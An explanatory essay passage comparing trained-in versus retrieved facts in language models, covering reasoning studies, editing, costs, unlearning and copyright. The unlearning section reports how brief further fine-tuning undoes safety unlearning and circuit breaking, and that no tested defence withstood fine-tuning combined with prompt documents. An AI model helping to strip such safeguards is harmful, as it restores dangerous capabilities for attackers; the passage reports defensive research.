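If a false report that Hollis won a recount gets into the datastore and the model repeats it, the error won't carry over to a new conversation without the report, because the weights haven't changed. Nor will an answer spoiled by a distracting passage, or an unsafe answer that the model gave only because documents were present, affect later conversations without those texts. A word that leaked during training, however, can turn up in any later conversation.

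The false report is still in the datastore, though, and the retriever may fetch it for the next person who asks. Deleting the report prevents that, but doesn't undo what the model already did, such as sending a letter to the wrong mayor. It also doesn't correct the system's saved notes or chat histories, which may bring the claim back into later prompts. If the developer trains a model on those histories, the claim can end up in the weights.

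The way a model uses documents also persists after the prompt is cleared, because it comes from the weights. A model that treated the false recount as true will probably do the same with the next false report. But the developer can find out which passage caused a particular mistake by removing passages one at a time and repeating the question. To do the same for a fact learned in training, they would have to retrain the model without it.

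## Whether reasoning can be separated from memorised facts

Whether a developer trains facts into a model or retrieves them at prompt time, the model's weights have to do the reasoning. Karpathy's proposed "cognitive core" would keep the ability to reason and leave most facts to an outside store. This works only if a model can reason without having memorised those facts, reasoning needs far fewer parameters than the facts do, and the model reasons as well with facts it looks up as with facts it has learned.

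*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, because most tasks need both. A task's position depends on how much a model has to transform information before answering. Naming the capital of Poland is near the knowledge end, and solving a puzzle with invented rules is near the reasoning end.

### What remains when memorised text is removed

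In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire removed memorised material from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and checked what else it lost.

They sorted parts of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when someone nudges the weights in a particular direction. Many texts rely on the same general skills, so the directions behind those skills have high curvature on average. A memorised passage relies on directions that hardly matter for other texts, so the average curvature of those directions is low. To separate them, Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

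W = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> C<sub>ij</sub> u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each piece responds to one pattern v<sub>j</sub> in the numbers entering the matrix and produces one pattern u<sub>i</sub> in the numbers leaving it, with strength C<sub>ij</sub>. The average curvature of a piece is roughly λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, where μ<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the incoming pattern occurs in ordinary text and λ<sub>i</sub> measures how much the outgoing pattern affects the loss. In the MLPs of three of the 32 layers, the researchers kept pieces in order of curvature, highest first, until these made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

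| Task | Share of the original score that remained (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The model kept almost all of its logical reasoning but lost most of its memorised text and some of its facts, mainly rare ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

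The result for mathematics makes the separation less clear. On a problem asking how many sheep three cities have together, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, up to the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. It could still work out which numbers to add but could no longer add them correctly. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or calculated them exactly using mechanisms that are easily disrupted. Either way, a developer who removes memorised facts could also damage arithmetic, which most people wouldn't call factual knowledge.

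Studies of training data point to a similar division. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 percent with a 35-billion-parameter one. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents almost never included the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample.

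The documents that helped with one mathematical question usually helped with others of the same kind, often because they showed the method in a formula or in code. The answer to each factual question relied on its own documents. This is good evidence that the models had learned reusable methods, but the questions covered only two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple equations. The study also traces skills to documents, not weights, so the same weights could still hold both methods and facts.

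A model can even learn some of these methods from text that contains no facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves algorithmic reasoning. But particular kinds of sequence improved particular abilities, which falls short of a general skill that would work on the affairs of Kelby's council.

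### Small models that reason well

The best evidence that reasoning needs few parameters comes from *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 3-billion-parameter model. Researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo trained the model on worked solutions from stronger models, then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table compares its percentage scores with those of other models on a school mathematics contest (AIME 2026), olympiad-level problems (IMO-AnswerBench), programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

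| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 46.2 | 56.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

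VibeThinker-3B nearly matches a model more than 200 times its size on mathematics and programming, but is well behind on science. Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain this. They argue that solving checkable problems reuses the same few operations, such as searching for a solution, testing it against the conditions and correcting errors. Training can compress these into a small number of parameters. Facts don't compress this way, because knowing one obscure date doesn't help a model recall another, so a model needs more parameters to cover more facts. Li's tests of obscure facts fit this account, since newer small models did no better than older ones of the same size.

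Extra reasoning also helped much less with science, since it can't supply facts the model lacks. Xu and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 32 times, check the main claims in each attempt and choose the best-supported answer. This removed about half of its errors on AIME maths problems, but only about a tenth of those on GPQA-Diamond science questions.

Size can't explain the whole gap, though. Qwen3.5-4B is almost as small and much worse at mathematics, yet it does better on the science questions. Some of VibeThinker-3B's weakness on those questions therefore probably comes from its training, which concentrated on mathematics and code.

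VibeThinker-3B is also not a cognitive core in Karpathy's sense. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which had already had ordinary pretraining. At 2 bits per parameter, 3 billion parameters have room for roughly 750 million short biographical facts. The worked solutions also came from large models with extensive knowledge. VibeThinker-3B therefore shows that a small model can hold strong reasoning skills, but not that a model could acquire them without the facts.

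Reasoning may also stop helping below a certain model size. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared models' quick answers on MMLU with their answers after reasoning. Some extremely small models gained nothing or got worse, because reasoning changed more correct answers to wrong ones than it fixed. MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge, so this result may apply less to puzzles.

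### Goedecke's objections

Goedecke's main doubt is that a model might be unable to reason without concrete examples. The Goodfire experiment counts against the simplest version of this, because OLMo-2 could still reason logically after losing most of its memorised text and many rare facts. But it kept the common facts, which are the most likely to serve as examples, and it had learned to reason before it lost the rest. A model might need examples to learn a technique but not to use it afterwards. In that case, a developer could prune a large model but couldn't train a core from scratch on text without facts.

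Goedecke also suspects that good reasoning needs broad abstractions, and that these need many parameters. He cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". Contest mathematics is a poor test of this idea, because the problem states the relevant concepts. Someone advising Kelby on a flood barrier has to recognise, without being told, that the problem is partly about insurance and partly about trust.

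His last objection is that a core could work as intended and still find few users if a larger model does the same job better. People once said that a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a phone would change everything. Small models passed that level, but he still called them mostly toys because larger models had improved as well.

### Combining two facts without writing out the steps

If reasoning were a general skill, separate from the facts it works on, a model should be able to combine any two facts it knows. Suppose a model has learned from one article that Marta Dunn is the mayor of Kelby, and from another that Dunn went to school in Leeds. When asked where the mayor of Kelby went to school, it can write "The mayor is Marta Dunn, who went to school in Leeds." Researchers have tested whether models can also answer such questions immediately, in this case with just "Leeds", which requires finding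 Dunn's name internally and using it to look up where she went to school.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented couples and the cities where the spouses were born. The training included 450 worked examples of questions that combined two facts, with and without written steps. The models learned the single facts and answered new combined questions well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they could not. Storing the facts in the right order across the layers did not help, nor did training the model to identify the spouse internally.

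Llama 3 8B did better than chance at combining two facts without writing out the steps when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20 percent of the time when only the first fact was new. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language, using what it had learned about Scala in pretraining.

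In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in models trained from scratch on 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could answer 97 percent of questions about single facts but almost none that required combining facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Adding statements that combined facts to the pretraining text raised accuracy to up to 76 percent for the people in those statements. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent in all nine formats the researchers tried. They suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

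Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, and much larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that training text is unlikely to answer directly, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34 percent of three-step questions right. Its reasoning can't be fully switched off, however, and Greenblatt sees a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

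A likely reason for the failures after fine-tuning is that training a model to state a fact doesn't make the fact available to later steps in its computation. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught models false facts about real subjects, such as a new citizenship, then asked questions like who leads the person's country. Answering requires looking up the country and then its leader, and the second lookup starts reading the country from the hidden states in the middle layers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could state the new fact, but its hidden state in those layers was no closer to the new country than before. When Shi replaced that hidden state with the one the original model produces on reading the new country's name, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from at most 28 percent to about 54 percent.

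Shi then built this into the training:

L = L<sub>LM</sub> + w (L<sub>read</sub> + L<sub>keep</sub>)

L<sub>read</sub> = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L<sub>LM</sub> is the usual next-token loss, and w is 3. To train in the fact that Marta Dunn is the mayor of Kelby, h would be the hidden state at the end of "the mayor of Kelby", and e would be the original model's hidden state for the text "This is about Marta Dunn". The loss pulls h towards e. L<sub>keep</sub> penalises changes to the hidden state at the end of the same phrase for a few other towns. The method assumes that the model has already learned about Dunn elsewhere.

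| Experiment | Where the two facts came from | Correct without written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | chance |
| Balesni and colleagues | One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | about 20 |
| Karmim and colleagues | Both from pretraining, people absent from combined statements | 1–2 |
| Karmim and colleagues | Both from pretraining, people in combined statements | up to 76 |
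| Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro | Both from pretraining | 60 |
| Shi, Qwen2.5-7B | One from ordinary fine-tuning, one from pretraining | 30 |
| Shi, Qwen2.5-7B | One from the new method, one from pretraining | 71 |

Shi's result is the best evidence here for a general skill. If a model had to learn how to combine each pair of facts separately, correcting one hidden state couldn't have restored the answers. The skill seems to work when the entity linking the two facts is one the model knows well from pretraining, like Scala or Japan. Karmim and colleagues' models had no such familiar entity. So the skill may be general but still depend on familiar people, places and things.

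The new method also did less harm. Qwen2.5-7B kept 92 percent of unrelated facts it had known, against 83 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

Silent reasoning matters less for a cognitive core than it might seem, because the model can write out its steps. Models can also reason silently over facts in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of every fact it might need and repeated them with the question, it answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly. That task needed only exact matching of names, but models had failed at tasks that needed little more when the facts were trained separately into their weights.

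### How well small models use facts they look up

Language models usually benefit more from looking up a missing fact than from reasoning for longer. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers are structured lists. Giving them the source page improved scores far more than extra reasoning did. With the page in the prompt, the strongest models did nearly as well on complex questions as on simple ones. Smaller models still had trouble combining the facts, even though all of them were on the page.

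*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Small models got stuck for lack of a fact more often than larger ones and were less able to use a relevant hint. This is a serious problem for the cognitive core, because a small model without facts would have to rely on lookups more than any other model.

It would also have to search well. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) studied a 1.7-billion-parameter model that tended to guess from its limited knowledge when it should have searched. Training it to imitate the searches of a 32-billion-parameter model raised its score only from 50.6 to 53.2, because the larger model's steps often depended on facts that the small one lacked. To address the guessing, the researchers trained the small model to look up everything essential before answering, though it still has to know what is essential.

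Large models also rely on what they already know when they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 models on search questions designed so that the models couldn't already know the answers. The models scored lower than on older tests and their ranking changed, which suggests that some successful searches on the older tests only confirmed what a model already knew. The new questions may also be harder.

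### A question that only an expert would ask

A woman sees a doctor about tiredness and easy bruising. Her spleen is enlarged and her platelet count is low. Leukaemia and liver disease are obvious possibilities. A doctor who knows Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder in which a fatty substance builds up in the organs, would also ask whether her bones ache. Her hips have hurt for years, but she blamed running and never mentioned it. Her answer would lead the doctor to order an enzyme test, which would confirm the disease.

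A model that had never learned about Gaucher disease could reason perfectly from everything the patient said and still send her to a cancer specialist, because the prompt doesn't include the decisive symptom or anything that would suggest asking about it.

If the model can search, a query about an enlarged spleen and few platelets would probably return a list of causes that includes Gaucher disease, with bone pain among its symptoms. The model could then ask about her bones. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) uses this approach. When its model is unsure, it can search a reference database for the most specific symptoms. But the instructions first tell the model to pick the two or three symptoms that would make an experienced geneticist think of a particular condition. Choosing those takes medical knowledge, as does deciding which causes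 on a long list to ask about. Search reduces how much the model has to know, but the model would still need a good general knowledge of medicine.

The few tests of models that ask their own questions support the same conclusion. *HPOQuest* (2026) has a model choose follow-up questions about a patient with a possible rare disease, and finds that the benefit of asking them depends partly on how much the model already knows. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites a test of interactive diagnosis in which models that reasoned well didn't necessarily collect evidence effectively. Ordinary medical benchmarks describe the whole case in advance, so they don't test how well a model collects evidence. Even so, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that accuracy on most of them tracks a model's knowledge more closely than its reasoning.

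Research on doctors is less clear. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites a study of 100 diagnostic errors in which researchers attributed only about 3 percent to gaps in knowledge, but it also cites critics who think such studies underestimate the role of these gaps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, concludes that gaps in knowledge and biased thinking contribute about equally. *Exploring delayed diagnosis in Gaucher disease* reports a survey of people affected by the disease, in which 37 percent blamed delays in diagnosis on lack of awareness of the disease and 25 percent blamed specialists who didn't connect the symptoms. It is hard to say whether those specialists lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

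### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing experiments edit models that have already learned to reason, train small models on the output of more knowledgeable ones, or stop at a small scale. A direct test would have to keep facts out of the weights from the start. A comment on the forum post *A Technique of Pure Reason* suggests that, during pretraining, the developer supply the knowledge needed to predict each passage but not the reasoning. Memorising the facts would then do little to improve the model's predictions, so it would have to learn the reasoning. Zhao, Feldman and their colleagues have done something close to this for individual facts, in models of up to 382 million parameters.

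At large scale, a developer could train three models at each of several sizes, such as 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, on the same text. The first would train normally. The second would have the facts supplied in its input, with those tokens left out of the loss. The third would have an equal number of randomly chosen tokens left out, to check that the second wasn't worse just because fewer tokens counted towards its loss. All three would then get the same reasoning training and the same search tool. The table shows how the second model should compare with the first.

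| Test | Skill and facts are separable | Facts carry the skill | Only expert judgement needs facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, without search | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Problems with every necessary fact in the prompt | Equal | Worse | Equal |
| Cases where the model must work out what to ask, with search | Equal | Worse | Worse |

The first test checks that training kept the facts out. Comparing models of different sizes would show whether reasoning needs few parameters. If it does, a 1-billion-parameter model without facts should reason about as well as a much larger ordinary model.

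The developer should also repeat the experiment while withholding more and more kinds of knowledge, starting with facts like birth dates and ending with facts like what a spleen does. Reasoning will presumably fail at some point. Karpathy would keep a basic curriculum, and developers could use that point to work out how much it has to contain.

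## What it takes to add, correct and remove a fact

Kelby will one day elect a new mayor to replace Marta Dunn, a newspaper may print a mistake about her, and she may ask a developer to delete what a system holds about her. How much work it takes to update the system in each case depends on where the developer put the facts.

### When training costs less than retrieval

Training in a set of facts costs money once. Retrieval adds a little to the cost of every question, because the model has to process the passages. If a training run costs C, retrieval adds t tokens to each prompt and each token costs p, training becomes cheaper after

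N = C / (t × p)

questions. In the tests by Liu and colleagues on obscure facts, a question took 75 tokens on its own and 827 with five chunks from a keyword search, so retrieval added 752. Suppose the training run costs $500 and the provider charges one dollar per million tokens. Retrieval then adds $0.00075 to each question, and training breaks even at about 665,000 questions. A service that answers 1,000 questions a day would need almost two years to get there.

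Real prices vary. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) uses $3 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet 4 in January 2026. With caching, many providers also charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have processed it recently. In *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), the first question about 163,000 tokens of legal documents cost 61 cents and the next one cost 5 cents, which implies a price of about 30 cents per million cached tokens.

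The amount of retrieved text varies even more. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one short sentence from a clean store added only 17 tokens. The system in *AgenticRAG* (2026), which searches repeatedly, used 52,300 tokens per question on a set of difficult searches, compared with 20,400 for a single search. The repeated searches raised recall for the top result from 8.4 to 49.6 percent. The table keeps the $500 training run fixed and varies everything else.

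| Retrieval | Extra tokens | Price per million | Break-even (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chunks, illustrative price | 752 | $1 | 665,000 |
| Five chunks, Claude Sonnet 4 price | 752 | $3 | 222,000 |
| Five chunks, cached | 752 | $0.30 | 2.2 million |
| One short sentence | 17 | $1 | 29 million |
| Repeated search | 52,300 | $1 | 9,600 |

The last row is too favourable to training, because the 52,300 tokens include reasoning that a trained model might also need. The row for cached chunks is too favourable to retrieval, because most questions bring up different passages. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) compares an assistant that has the same compact index in every prompt with one that receives newly retrieved text at every turn. The second used 18 percent more prompt tokens but cost 30 percent more, because less of its prompt came from the cache. The assistants also differed in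 other ways, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference.

Caching helps most when a developer puts every document in every prompt, but that approach is expensive. *Attention Is Not Retention* estimates that, at 1,000 questions a day, including 10,000 short facts in every prompt would cost $141,000 a year, compared with $456 for retrieving ten facts per question. Even if caching cut the price of the full prompt to a tenth, it would cost about 30 times as much as retrieval.

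### Costs that the formula leaves out

A plain keyword index costs very little to build, but some systems use a language model to organise the store, which costs more. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) measured one of these, A-MEM, which used 108 million tokens to build its memories of users' histories and 3.4 million to answer the questions. At a dollar per million tokens, building the store would cost $108, and the developer would have to pay some of that again whenever the histories changed.

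Training also has costs that the formula leaves out. It treats the trained model as costing the same to run as the original, but the 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained took 0.71 seconds per question, compared with 0.39 for the original model reading five chunks. They hadn't yet optimised the software for serving it. *TRACER* (2026) uses a similar formula for training an agent to keep less text in its prompt. By that formula, a $2,800 training campaign pays for itself in 24 days at 1,000 sessions a day, but the paper notes that this leaves out delays, maintenance and the value of any change in the quality of the work.

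The developer should usually choose the more accurate method, even if it uses more tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, retrieval adds 75 cents to the cost of a thousand answers. A single letter to the wrong mayor could easily cost Kelby's council more than that.

Frequent changes to the facts further favour retrieval. If the developer has to repeat the $500 run every month, training breaks even only at 665,000 questions a month, or about 22,000 a day. Each run can also erase facts learned in earlier runs. Liu and colleagues trained a model on six sets of facts in turn, and after the last it retained 19.3 percent of what it had learned from the first. Mixing a sample of the earlier text into each new run raised this to 84.8 percent.

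An 8-billion-parameter model with this kind of mixing also became worse at learning. Its recall of a new set straight after training fell from 76 percent for the first set to 38 percent for the sixth. Some of that drop may be specific to the method, which limits each weight to a narrow range. Over a full cycle of updates, the model also lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 3.0 to 4.7 points on three other general tests.

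Liu and colleagues think the biggest drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one set of weights, and training changes the weights. The developer must then repeat the tests, because training in a fact can also change unrelated answers. Adding an article to a datastore leaves the tests of the model valid, although the developer may still want to retest the whole system.

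### Editing one fact in the weights

A developer who wants to change only the name of Kelby's mayor can edit the weights directly instead of training on articles. ROME, a method from 2022, treats an MLP as a lookup table. It records k, the list of numbers that reaches one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, at the word "Kelby". It then searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Dunn", and replaces W with

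W′ = W + (v − Wk) × k<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup> / (k<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k)

where C is the average of kk<sup>T</sup> over ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited matrix produces the new output for Kelby. For another input k<sub>2</sub>, the output changes by the same correction, v − Wk, multiplied by

s = k<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>2</sub> / (k<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k)

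If s is 0, the edit doesn't affect the other input. If s is 0.1, the other input receives a tenth of the correction. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the two lists of numbers are, regardless of how the facts are logically related. The name of the next town might have a similar list, so the output for it might change when it shouldn't. A fact that follows from Dunn's election might have a very different list and stay the same when it should change.

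*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines the ripple effects of an edit as all the facts that a model would have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. An edit that moved Rome from Italy to France would change far more facts, including which country the Colosseum is in and which language people speak around it.

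Editing methods usually change the fact itself but often fail to update the facts that follow from it. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that direct edits usually succeed more than 90 percent of the time, while edited models rarely get implied facts right more than half the time. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 edits to well-known subjects, where an edit tends to have the most consequences. The table gives the results in percent, with examples from Kelby.

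| What the edited model should do | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the subject by another name | The mayor of "Kelby-on-Arl" is Dunn | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Follow a logical implication | Hollis no longer holds the office | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Combine the edit with a fact about the new answer | Where Kelby's mayor went to school | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| Reach the edit from another subject | Who is mayor of the town where a given poet was born | 0 | 0 | 0 |
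| Keep other answers to the same question | A new twin town leaves the old ones in place | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep other facts about the subject | The river that runs through Kelby | 22 | 60 | 50 |

The two newer methods clearly did less harm than MEMIT, but they were hardly better at carrying an edit through to its logical implications. They also damaged many of the other facts about the same subject, so even a narrow edit needs checking.

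*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* offers a way to predict which other facts an edit will change. The method calculates the direction in which training would move the weights to learn each fact, then compares the directions for two facts. The more similar the directions, the more an edit to one fact affects the other, even if the facts are unrelated or contradict each other. This similarity is close to the overlap that Kaplan and colleagues measured between new and old places, and developers can use it as another check before an edit.

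*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that lists, for each edit, the related facts that should change and those that should stay the same. When the president of the United States changes from Biden to Trump, the First Lady should change too, but the capital and currency should not. The method can then train on both lists. However, it relies on rules to generate the consequences of an edit, and no rule is likely to cover everything that follows from an election in Kelby.

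### Replacing a document

With retrieval, the developer deletes the old profile of Hollis and adds the report of Dunn's election. The model can then infer many of the consequences, because the report is in its prompt and models are much better at combining facts in the prompt than facts they were recently trained on.

But replacing one article in the datastore can also leave other documents out of date. A page about the council may still name Hollis as its chair, and a visitor guide may still invite people to his open evening. The developer can at least search the datastore for "Hollis" and read the results, which nobody can do with the weights.

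Feldman and colleagues point out that ordinary retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the old fact also remains there. Correcting the datastore therefore makes the right answer available without removing the wrong one.

### Why an unlearned fact can come back

Unlearning means training a model so that it no longer produces a fact or a skill. Ye and colleagues found that it can damage unrelated answers. Even when it works, the fact may still be in the weights, because the training can change the output by disrupting only the last step of recall while earlier layers still gather the same information about the fact's subject. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that models had stored but couldn't recall, so a model's failure to produce a fact is poor evidence that the fact has been removed.

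A stronger test is to train the model a little more and see how quickly the fact returns. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer, are enough to undo existing safeguards of this kind. It quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

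Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods tested, trains added weights at several layers so that hidden states stay the same on harmless text but end up at right angles to their original direction on unwanted text. This is meant to scramble the information that later layers need. However, the original weights are still there, and anyone with a copy of the model can train it again.

Removing a fact completely is easier if the developer stored the update that added it separately from the model. Liu and colleagues keep their update in its own file, and subtracting that file restores the released model exactly. However, this removes every fact in the file at once, and it can't remove facts that the model learned in pretraining. Removing those would take a new training run without the text that contained them.

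A developer can delete an entry from an outside store with one database operation and confirm that it is gone. With a limited memory model such as Co-LMLM, this should remove most of the model's access to the fact. An ordinary model loses access only to the document and may still have the fact in its weights. Backups may also still hold a copy of the entry.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

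O'Brien and colleagues tried to make unlearning unnecessary. They filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

A language model first drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. Any training document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The stricter of two filters removed all suspect documents, or 8.4 percent of the main pretraining documents. The milder one used a small classifier to check the suspect documents in the data for the final stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

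The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it, while safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. The attack used only about 0.05 percent as much text as the original training, so someone with more data and computing power might still be able to teach the subject from scratch.

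The filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, so a model that had never learned a dangerous method could still help someone who found the method with a search tool. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no defence the group tried withstood an attacker who combined further training with documents in the prompt.

The models lacked most of what they would otherwise have memorised on the subject, yet they could still use that information when it was in the prompt. This is a weakness for safety, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep facts outside the weights. The models had kept their general biology, though, so we can't tell from this result how well they would do without it.

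Filtering pretraining data is of little use for removing an individual fact. The developer has to choose the subject before pretraining, and the filter discards harmless documents along with dangerous ones. Removing one fact later, such as the name of a mayor, would require pretraining a new model, which is impractical.

### Copyright in the weights and in the prompt

Copyright law protects how an author expresses facts, but not the facts themselves, so anyone may report that Dunn won the election. Disputes arise when a model has memorised an article's wording, or when a chatbot retrieves the article and repeats its wording.

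In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the disputed lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters. On this view, the weights contain a copy even if no one prompts the model for it. Hogan Lovells reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the words as probabilities, and that it ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

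EU law has an exception that lets people copy works for text and data mining. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the Munich court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* adds that the judges accepted that removing data from a trained model is hard, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests output filters, licences and retraining as possible responses. A filter would stop the model from printing the lyrics, but by the court's reasoning the weights would still contain a copy. The ruling was not final, and OpenAI announced it would appeal.

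An American court treated memorisation differently in Kadrey v. Meta, also in 2025. As Taylor Wessing explains, memorisation mattered to the court only because a model might reproduce a book and so harm its sales, and the authors who sued hadn't shown that it did. The court didn't consider whether the weights were a copy.

Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, has a case against Google at the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, that concerns retrieval. The court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises the advice that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave on November 3, 2026. Szpunar thinks the mining exception generally permits training. One condition is lawful access, which rules out pirate sites, according to Cornelißen's summary, *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026).

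For retrieval, Advocate General Szpunar sees two ways to infringe a publisher's rights. A chatbot might bypass a paywall or another technical barrier to reach the article, or its answer might follow the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the bare facts is allowed. The table of contents in Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, classes retrieval as an "online use" of a press publication and treats training separately.

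In the case, someone asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the answer described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar thought this answer probably didn't infringe the publisher's rights. His advice doesn't bind the judges, who had yet to rule.

Similar arguments are under way in the United States. Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026) reports that the foundation behind Wikipedia has asked a judge to treat training as fair use but to require chatbots that fetch pages to follow the pages' licences. CNN sued the search company Perplexity in May 2026 over its use of retrieved articles, according to Rijo's *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation* (2026). A federal appeals court ruled against a legal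 research company that had used Westlaw's material, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges said the case wasn't a generative AI case.

So neither route is legally safe in every court. Retrieval exposes the developer to a claim each time an answer draws too heavily on an article, but the developer can remove the article the same day. Training may need no permission, but if the model memorises protected text, the developer may have no practical way to remove it. Rewriting the articles about Kelby in many different ways before training should reduce this risk, because training then does less to reinforce any one author's sentences.

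### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have wrong information about them corrected and, in some circumstances, to have their data erased. If a datastore gives the wrong birth date for someone, the developer can find the entry, correct it and show that person the result.

It isn't clear how far these rights apply to a model's weights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that the regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. If it doesn't, a request for correction or erasure may extend to the model. An edit might fix the date but leave Dunn's age wrong, and an output filter would hide the data without erasing it.

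### Who may see a fact

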